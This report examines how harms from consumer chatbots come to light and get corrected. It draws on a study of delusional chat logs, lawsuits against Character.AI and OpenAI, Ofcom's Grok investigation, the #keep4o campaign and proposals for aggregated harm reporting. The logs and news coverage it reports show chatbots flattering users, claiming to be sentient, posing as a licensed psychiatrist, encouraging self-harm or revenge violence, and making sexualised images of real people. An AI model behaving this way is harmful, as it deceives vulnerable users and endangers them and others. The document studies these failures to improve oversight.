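Company statistics count people in crisis but don't show how their conversations developed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on the chats of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from a chatbot. Some came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people with such experiences. The chats contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations.

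A language model checked each message for 28 features, such as a user declaring love or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. Its decisions matched the majority decision of human reviewers in 77.9% of a test sample. Because suicidal and violent messages are sensitive, two of the researchers also read every user message the model had flagged as either. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages and 82 of 133 violent ones.

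After a suicidal message, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases. All 19 people had treated the chatbot as conscious at some point, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient.

Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at a similar point. Affection may keep people talking, but people who already intend to talk for a long time may also become more affectionate. The chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest shortly after the user had done so, which suggests it often followed the user's lead.

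These transcripts confirm that the harmful replies were real and show what came before them, which Reddit posts rarely do. They can't show how common such conversations are because everyone in the study had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, and too few were with GPT-5 to compare the two models.

Medical records are another source, independent of the companies and the press. Moore and colleagues cite a review by Olsen and colleagues of a large sample of psychiatrists' notes, which found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them. Doctors see the illness and often know the patient's history, but they are unlikely to record chatbot use if they never ask about it.

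### Courts and regulators

The FTC announced its orders to companion-chatbot companies on September 11, 2025. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* lists the recipients as Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC doesn't appear to have published what it learned. In January 2026, a lawyer at the firm that represented Garcia filed a freedom of information request for the agency's assessments of the risk to children.

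In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and did not accept the argument that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and several others, and promised new safety features for users under 18. Character.AI had already announced that it would end open-ended role-play for minors. The settlement may have made the product safer, but it also meant no trial would decide whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

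In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general also wrote to chatbot developers, warning that "sycophantic and delusional" outputs might break consumer protection and children's privacy laws, according to Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny*. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that its chatbots had led children into self-harm. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a fake licence number.

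On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. The company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, though Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that high computing and staff costs had also been causing losses of $8 million to $9 million a month. Character.AI hoped to use the bankruptcy to resolve the private lawsuits and state investigations, and to complete a sale by early December. If it found no buyer, it planned to close the service.

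Character.AI's privacy policy allows it to disclose chat transcripts as part of a sale. A group of attorneys general filed a notice asking for protection for these sensitive conversations and the many children who use the service. National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* puts the group at 40 states, while WGMD's *Delaware Joins States Seeking Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists Delaware and 23 others. The transcripts are also evidence, so if a buyer deleted them to protect users' privacy, families with claims could lose the best record of what the chatbot told their children.

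Families and former users filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, and Florida sued in June 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued on October 14. These states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. This may be easier to prove than a link between ChatGPT and a particular death, because the states can compare the company's public claims with what it knew at the time. A California court is handling many of the private lawsuits in a single proceeding.

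Another suit filed that day concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities. Unlike a Reddit thread, a court can order OpenAI to disclose whether its systems flagged that conversation and whether anyone saw the warning, but the court became involved only after his death.

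None of these cases had reached a verdict by mid-October 2026. The FTC had not announced an outcome of its broader investigation of AI companies when Keith reported on it, and California's first referral figures under SB 243 were still to come.

### What each mechanism did

The table lists each mechanism's earliest important finding on this harm and compares the mechanisms on the same five tasks as before: noticing a fault, confirming it, estimating its prevalence, tracing its cause and getting it corrected.

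| Mechanism | Who ran it | What it noticed first | Tasks it performed | Tasks it could not perform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings in the product | Chatbot companies | No public warning came from ratings | None on the public record | Reliable noticing, because users with delusions are often satisfied |
| Public posts and press reports | Users, relatives and journalists | Spiritual delusions, spring 2025 | Noticing | The other four, because the chats were mostly private and nobody had to respond |
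| Red-teaming | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Harmful advice to an invented 13-year-old, August 2025 | Noticing and confirming | Estimating prevalence, because testers wrote the prompts; tracing and correcting, because they had no access to the system |
| Evaluation by the company | OpenAI | Signs of crisis in 0.07% to 0.15% of weekly users, October 2025 | Confirming, a rough estimate of prevalence, and correcting some replies | Tracing how many crises ChatGPT caused, because the estimates had no comparison group |
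| Study of donated chats | University researchers | Encouragement after some suicidal messages, March 2026 | Confirming, with clues to the cause | Estimating prevalence, because participants had all reported harm; correcting, because they had no control over the product |
| Incident database | OECD | Delusions already in the press, May 2025 | None, though it kept a record | All five, because it relied on news articles and had no powers |
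| Lawsuits | Families, states and courts | A 14-year-old's death, 2024 | Noticing single cases, and some correcting through settlements | Estimating prevalence, because few families sue; no verdict has yet settled the cause |
| Orders to companies | FTC | Concerns already public, September 2025 | None on the public record | Unclear, because the companies' answers are not public |

The table lists the corrections as OpenAI's because only the company could change ChatGPT, but it acted after the Reddit posts, the press reports, the outside tests and the Raine lawsuit. These all came within a few months, while OpenAI was also watching its own data, so outsiders can't tell which of them led to which change. It would be unfair to conclude from the order alone that OpenAI would have done nothing without the outside scrutiny.

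Tracing the cause of a harm like this means finding out why the model gave a dangerous answer and whether that answer made someone ill. An engineer may be able to explain the answer, for example by discovering that the model's safeguards weaken in long conversations. To establish that the answer made someone ill, an investigator would also need to know the person's history and how they would probably have fared without it. OpenAI has made some progress on the first problem, but no mechanism has publicly solved the second.

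Ratings do badly in the table partly because companies rarely publish them. Anthropic's study of rated chats found risky conversations, but only because researchers searched for them instead of waiting for approval to drop. The emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March 2025 could also have been a warning if someone had recognised the senders' delight as a possible symptom.

### Five other kinds of fault

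A mechanism that works poorly for mental health crises may work well for another fault. In the next table, user feedback includes ratings and public posts, and evaluation includes the analysis of real conversations.

| Fault | User feedback | Red-teaming | Evaluation | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of quality | Often the earliest sign, because regular users know what to expect | Little help, because the fault appears without provocation | Good at confirming and measuring, if the tests run on the public service | Poor, because a bad answer seldom causes a recorded injury |
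| Flattery | Ratings can hide it, because many users enjoy it, though posts expose extreme cases | Shows how far a model will go along with a false belief | The best measure, once someone has written a suitable test | Late, because it records only cases with serious consequences |
| Rare dangerous answers | A matter of luck, because most users never get one | The best way to find them, because testers can search on purpose | Needs a huge random sample or a targeted search | Valuable, because it can show that an answer actually hurt someone |
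| Unequal treatment of groups | Raises suspicions, but each user usually sees only their own results | Finds examples by changing one detail of a request | The best proof, because testers can compare many matched requests | Can prompt an investigation, but one complaint rarely proves a pattern |
| Harm to people who don't use the product | Weak, because they have no conversation to rate | Shows whether the product will help to harm others | Finds threats in logs, but not what happened afterwards | The best channel, because a victim needs no account |

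The entries for sudden quality loss are based mainly on the Claude faults of 2025 and 2026, when users complained before Anthropic's evaluations detected the problem. Users would find it harder to notice that an app had suddenly stopped recommending a crisis line. Programmers can spot a change in a tool they use every day, but most people don't know what a chatbot normally says to someone who is suicidal.

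Flattery can be measured more easily than it can be defined. Moore and colleagues found it in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but they counted as flattery any summary of what the user had just said, which a good therapist also gives. It is more worrying that 37.5% of messages credited the user or the user's ideas with great significance. One chatbot described a user's insight as the kind of thing that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP". A company that uses a test that doesn't separate ordinary warmth from such praise may make its product colder without making it more honest.

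The transcripts also show how hard it is to find rare dangerous answers by random sampling. Only 69 of the 391,562 messages were confirmed as suicidal, so a random sample of 10,000 would have contained about two, even though all these people had reported harm. The roughly seven replies that encouraged self-harm would probably not have appeared. The researchers found these replies by having a language model label every message and then counting which labels followed the suicidal ones. The model may still have missed messages that used euphemisms.

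Unequal treatment can depend on a person's condition as well as on sex or race. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported more harmful behaviour by AI than other respondents. They may have raised dangerous subjects more often, so the survey doesn't prove that chatbots treat them worse in the same situation. To test that, an evaluator could send the same question with and without an earlier mention of suicidal thoughts. The survey also found that people with more severe conditions were less keen for a chatbot to escalate a crisis to others. A company that relied on users' preferences might therefore give the least protection to the people at greatest risk.

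In Moore and colleagues' study, chatbots responded worst when other people were at risk. When users expressed violent thoughts, chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%, though one passage of the paper gives the second figure as 17%. One user wanted to kill staff at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested trying to bring her back first and taking revenge afterwards if he still wanted to.

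The company's staff could not have given that reply a thumbs-down, and the user didn't want to. OpenAI's monitoring is stronger for threats to others than for self-harm. Under the policy it described in August 2025, trained reviewers examine conversations in which users appear to be planning to hurt others, and they may contact the police about an imminent threat. People outside the conversation depend on that review because they usually don't know about the danger and so can't report it.

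## Whether community feedback can replace formal oversight

Users and their relatives drew attention to several faults before any company or authority did. This raises the question of whether AI products need a regulator, since public complaints and customers' freedom to leave might be enough to make companies correct their faults.

### The case for relying on users

No agency could employ enough testers to match ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, who try the product in many languages and for purposes its designers never considered. Users also notice problems quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering four days after starting to release it, and Claude's users complained of worse answers before Anthropic's own tests had revealed a problem. A public authority would be unlikely to have opened an investigation that quickly.

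Users can also complain about harms that nobody has defined yet, whereas a reporting law must define in advance what companies report. When the Reddit thread about "Chatgpt induced psychosis" appeared in spring 2025, legislators had not yet discussed chatbots and delusions in any detail, but partners and parents could already describe what was happening at home.

People on a forum don't need the company's permission to publish what they find and have no contract to lose. Public authorities are independent too, but they often lack money and expertise. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) notes that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in fiscal year 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic.

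Dai and colleagues add a political argument, comparing the operators of widely used AI systems with governments, which need the continuing consent of the people they govern. On this view, the public should be able to object to a system after its release, and the objection should have some effect. Dai and colleagues want organised reporting and don't propose to abolish regulators, but someone who distrusts governments could use the same reasoning to argue for leaving oversight to users.

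### What a complaint needs to succeed

Users are best at noticing faults. They can sometimes confirm a fault, but they can rarely measure how common it is or trace its cause, and only the company can correct it.

A complaint leads to a correction only if the person harmed recognises the harm and the complaint reaches someone able and willing to act. A man who is grateful that a chatbot has confirmed his suspicions does not recognise the harm, and neither does a five-year-old whose toy explains how to light a match. A relative can sometimes complain instead, but only after finding out about the conversation.

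The second condition can go unmet even when the company reads the complaint. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers read users' forum posts but could not open the conversations behind them. A parent may complain about a talking toy to the toymaker when the fault lies in another company's model.

The makers of Portrait AI, an app that made people of colour look white, understood the complaint and apologised, but had not fixed the fault by the time researchers studied the case. Relying on user feedback assumes that bad publicity or lost customers will usually make a company willing to fix a problem. Two recent, vocal campaigns test that assumption.

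### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people. Grok undressed women and children in these photographs on request. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

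Because many of the images were public, outsiders could measure the problem as well as complain about it, even without access to the company's logs. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, the research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and an AI model judged that 2% showed someone aged 18 or younger. The cause was also clear, since Grok was doing what people asked and nothing stopped it.

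X's first responses to the misuse of Grok did not correct the problem. Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* reports that X first warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. X then limited image creation to paying subscribers, who could still create images as before.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on January 5, gave it until January 9 to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on January 12. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties in question, which include assessing risks before making a significant change to the service and preventing people from seeing illegal intimate images. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

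Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026) reports that xAI restricted image editing for all Grok users late on January 14. X promised that the tool would stop undressing real people, but only in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026).

The restriction came two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, but X was also under pressure from others. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that the European Commission had ordered X the week before to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. British ministers were promising new criminal offences, and the public was still complaining. Nobody outside the company can say which of these mattered most. But X had known about the complaints for some time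 and had responded with a warning and a paywall. It restricted the function for everyone only after authorities that could fine it became involved.

The restriction also didn't end the problem. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, October 14, 2026) reports that Ofcom had found Grok still making sexualised images. X had changed its age restrictions in the meantime, and the case was moving to the decision phase. In early December, Vergnolle still treated the European Commission's investigation, opened on January 26, as undecided.

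People recognised this harm immediately and told the company in public, so the company had the feedback it needed but was unwilling to act on it. Many of the women and children in the pictures were not subscribers, so they could not put pressure on the company by cancelling. The case also weakens the claim that community feedback is independent, because much of the protest against Grok took place on X, which Musk owns.

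### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI's customers had more power over the company. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) notes that OpenAI also retired several older models at the same time, and that losing GPT-4o was the biggest single complaint in a Reddit discussion with OpenAI's staff.

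TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that some people in that discussion said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Altman soon promised to restore the model for Plus subscribers. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI to stop removing older models after 4o user outcry* that on August 12 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the abrupt removal an oversight and promised to give notice in future. A regulator would have struggled to obtain both promises in five days.

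What users were telling OpenAI is less clear. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts published on X between August 6 and 14. Two researchers read every post. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described dependence on it for work. Some did both, and more than half fitted none of the study's ten categories.

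Many users objected to how OpenAI had made the change. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also mentioned users' rights or consent, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The share was 51.6% in the 31 posts that used the strongest language, such as "forced", though Lai treats this result as only suggestive because there were so few posts. The full set of posts came from 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, so it represents a small, active group.

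These posts mostly express customers' preferences, which a company has good reason to take seriously. Some also complain about safety. People wrote that the model had helped them through depression and that losing it overnight had hurt them. These accounts are evidence about how to withdraw a companion, and Lai recommends archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model.

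The petition to bring back GPT-4o is not evidence that the model was safe to keep. Most of the delusional conversations that Moore and colleagues studied were with GPT-4o, and OpenAI had just acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognise delusion or dependence. Lin (2025), in *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, points out that OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less sycophantic, so some users may have been asking for a trait that the company considered a fault. Users whom GPT-4o had comforted and users whose delusions it had confirmed could both have signed the petition in good faith.

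GPT-4o may have helped most of its devoted users and seriously harmed a few. To find out, someone would have to follow both groups and compare them with similar people who had moved to GPT-5. The campaign couldn't do that, and OpenAI restored the model before anyone else could.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused the company of breaking its promise to give plenty of notice. This time the protest did not stop the removal, according to AI Newspaper Today's *The #Keep4o Movement*, a second-hand account that puts the model's loyal users at about 0.1% of the total, or 800,000 people. The campaign's later page, *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements*, still called for the model's return.

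The campaigners were better organised in February than in August, but their complaint was much the same. OpenAI may have decided that it could accept losing the customers who were left. Whatever the reason, both outcomes depended on the company's judgement of its own interests, and no outside body examined whether either decision was good for users.

A regulator that ordered a company to withdraw a harmful AI companion would probably meet the same resistance, including protests from many of the people it meant to protect. For *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models*, Naito (2025) read 150 Japanese and English posts from August 8 and 9, in which people often described GPT-4o as a trusted partner or an AI boyfriend. The paper also considers what such attachment means for the acceptance of regulation.

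### Slow cases and narrow laws

Formal oversight was slow in the Grok case. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Ofcom's investigation must not take "months and months", but nine months later Ofcom had not decided whether X had broken the law.

Some of the delay comes from following a fair procedure. Ofcom has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision if it finds a failure, and let the company respond in full before making a final decision. Ofcom (2026) argued in February that this process makes its decisions "stick". In the most serious cases it can ask a court to block a site sooner, but it doesn't expect to do so routinely because of the effect on freedom of expression. A sound decision a year later does little to help a woman whose picture is circulating, although the next company to release such a tool may take notice of it.

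The UK's Online Safety Act also does not cover a chatbot if users can talk only to the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases to answer them, and it cannot generate pornography. Ofcom could therefore investigate X over images that Grok's account had created and users had shared there, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, although the same company had made both versions of Grok. It could only consider whether the standalone service had proper age checks for pornography.

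A companion app that led someone into a delusion could fall completely outside the Act. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* quotes Kendall acknowledging that the law does not cover all chatbots and promising to look for a remedy. Forum users can discuss any chatbot, whether or not the Act covers it.

Regulators also rely on companies for much of what they know. According to Vergnolle, X's risk reports never assessed Grok, even though the EU's Digital Services Act is supposed to make large platforms examine the risks of their services. Reports of harm may not fill the gap. Makers of medical devices had to report harm to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long before ChatGPT existed. Yet *General framework governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the reports the FDA had received on about 950 devices with AI functions, and judged the reporting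 system insufficient for assessing whether the devices were safe and effective.

Politicians can press a regulator to act or to hold back. Kendall wanted a quick result. City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X* reports that a US State Department official warned Britain against banning X, and that Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor. A regulator that expects a trade dispute may well hesitate to impose a large fine, though neither episode shows that Ofcom changed its decisions.

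These faults are serious, but most can be fixed. A parliament can widen a law or pay for more staff. Ofcom can already legally require a company to provide information and fine it for an inaccurate answer, whereas public complaints don't give anyone the right to see a company's logs. Community feedback can't replace that power, though it can help a regulator decide where to use it.

Ofcom has begun to connect user feedback and formal oversight in another part of its work. According to Ofcom (2026), X submitted its first quarterly report in October on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content. Users still find the material, and X now has to account to Ofcom for its response.

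### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose a more complete system, which they call aggregated individual reporting. It has three parts:

1. People affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it.
2. An administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves.
3. When the combined reports show a certain pattern, the administrator takes action.

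The first part excludes most incident databases, because they collect news about AI in general. The second excludes a complaints desk that closes each case separately. A forum lacks the third. The administrator should know in advance which results would lead to action, such as a rollback, a warning or a request for more data.

The system could accept reports from relatives as well as users, which would help when the user does not recognise the harm. It could also accept accounts of a long series of conversations. A woman whose partner was in a delusional spiral could report that the chatbot had been calling him a chosen one for two weeks, even without a transcript. Her report would be hard to verify on its own, but the administrator could look for other reports of the same behaviour after the same update.

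Dai and colleagues suspect that informal aggregation helps to explain why OpenAI reacted so differently to two problems in 2025. Likes and reposts on X quickly made it obvious that many people found the April update too flattering, while the stories of spiritual delusions on Reddit, and the magazine articles about them, remained individual accounts. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, as they recognise, because OpenAI could fix the first problem by rolling back the update and had no such easy fix for the second.

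Much depends on who runs the system.

| Administrator | Advantages | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| The company that makes the product | Knows the date of every update, can gather more data and can change the product | Can define the problem too narrowly, ignore the result or keep it secret |
| An organisation that uses the product | Can change how its own people use it and put pressure on the supplier | Cannot repair the product and hears only from its own users |
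| An outsider, such as a charity or public authority | Can publish the result or take legal action | Knows little beyond the reports and may run out of money |

One hospital offers a small example of the middle arrangement. Its doctors reported errors by an AI program that writes up medical appointments, and the reports suggested that the program tended to make mistakes with drugs that patients take on a schedule. The hospital could warn its doctors and tell the supplier, but it couldn't change the program.

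Charities have had mixed results. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, collected reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for these videos and that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything as a result. UberCheats, a browser extension that let couriers check their pay, no longer exists.

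A public authority seems the best choice to run a user reporting system for consumer chatbots, if it can demand usage figures and conversation samples from the company. It would then be doing formal oversight, with users supplying much of the evidence. Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so its benefits remain a prediction. People might flood it with false reports or never hear that it exists.

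### Vaccines and bank complaints

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) shows why it matters to analyze reports together. It accepts reports of health problems after vaccination. Any single report may describe a coincidence, since people also fall ill for other reasons. Staff at the two federal health agencies that run the system therefore look for problems reported unusually often with a particular vaccine, then investigate them.

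Doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign. Researchers later analysed the VAERS reports and found that the increased risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that routinely breaking down the reports by age and sex could have identified this group sooner. A chatbot authority could likewise separate out reports from teenagers, or from people who use a product mainly at night.

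The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees banks and lenders, runs a complaint database that, unlike VAERS, can help resolve individual cases. The bureau passes each complaint to the company concerned, which has to respond, so a customer whose bank has charged her twice may get her money back. But this procedure focuses attention on her case rather than on whether the bank has overcharged thousands of others. Academics have found such trends by analysing the complaints together, so the data could also be used to detect widespread problems.

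Dai and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, insights from this database have not triggered further enforcement or legislation. This does not prove that there was none, because an agency can choose whom to investigate partly on the basis of complaints and never mention it. Even if they are wrong about enforcement, the contrast with VAERS holds because the two systems handle reports differently when they arrive.

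A single authority could send a mother's complaint about a chatbot to the company and require an answer. It could also add the complaint to a total for that version of the product.

### A ratio of four

To look for an unusual pattern, analysts of drug and vaccine reports often compare shares of reports. Suppose that an authority has received 2,000 reports about one version of a chatbot, and 40 of them mention that it encouraged someone to stop taking medication. Among 10,000 reports about other versions, 50 mention this harm. The reporting ratio is

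(40 / 2,000) / (50 / 10,000) = 2% / 0.5% = 4

The harm makes up four times as large a share of the reports on this version as on the others. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 2.6 to 6. The authority has good reason to investigate, but it doesn't yet know whether the version is dangerous, let alone four times as dangerous as the others.

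Publicity alone can produce this effect. Suppose a newspaper reported one such case and named the version, and 30 of the 40 people wrote in only because they had read the article. Without those 30, the ratio would be about 1. Their experiences may be real, but users of the other versions may have had just as many and seen no article that prompted them to report.

Under-reporting distorts the comparison between versions mainly when its rate differs between them. If only half of the people with this complaint reported it, whichever version they used, both shares would fall by about half and the ratio would stay close to 4. But if one version is so agreeable that only eight of the 40 people recognise the harm, the ratio falls to about 0.8, and that version looks slightly safer than the rest.

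Unrelated complaints can hide the harm too. If an update also makes the app slow and 6,000 people complain about that, the same 40 reports become 0.5% of the total.

| Situation | Reports of the harm on this version | Ratio to other versions |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 40 of 2,000 | 4 |
| Without 30 reports prompted by an article | 10 of 1,970 | About 1 |
| Most users fail to recognise the harm | 8 of 1,968 | About 0.8 |
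| 6,000 extra complaints about a slow app | 40 of 8,000 | 1 |

The ratio also doesn't account for how much each version is used. Suppose the company reveals that the suspect version had 20 million conversations in the period and the others had 25 million combined, which works out to two reports of the harm per million conversations in both groups. The ratio would then be high only because users of the suspect version complained less about everything else.

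*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that incident counts can similarly make a more harmful system look the same as a more widely used one, and recommends estimating exposure and harm separately. Outsiders can calculate the reporting ratio from public reports, but only the company knows the number of conversations. If the ratio exceeded some threshold, an authority could demand that number and a random sample of conversations from both versions. Monitoring posts with a method such as PuLSE would lead to the same demand.

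### Reporting systems in other industries

Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 reporting systems, most of them American government programmes for medicine, transport and computer security. Many of these systems began after a disaster. In the 1930s, more than 100 people died from Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine sold without safety testing. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to provide evidence that a drug was safe before selling it, and in 1962 it required them to report harmful reactions once a drug was on sale.

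The FDA requires drug manufacturers to report adverse events and lets doctors and patients report them voluntarily. Gailmard and colleagues recommend the same combination for AI, because purely voluntary systems tend to miss events and receive incomplete information even when the law protects the people who report. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, and anyone else could report whatever they had experienced. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) presents adverse event reporting as a starting point that need not place further requirements on companies.

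Reporting deadlines in other industries can be short. Developers of automated driving systems, for example, have had to send accident data to the US road-safety agency within a day. A car company usually knows when its vehicle has hit something, but a chatbot company often doesn't hear of an injury, so much of that information would have to come from voluntary reports.

Gailmard and colleagues also advise authorities to start with narrow definitions, because vague ones bring in so many trivial reports that staff overlook the serious ones. The FDA started its Sentinel monitoring programme this way and widened it later. For consumer AI, however, narrow definitions can miss harms that nobody foresaw. A list of severe events drawn up in 2023 would probably have included security breaches and dangerous instructions, but not people believing that a chatbot had chosen them for a sacred mission.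 The list can stay short for companies, which face penalties if they fail to report, but the public's form needs a free-text box, and the authority needs someone to read the responses.
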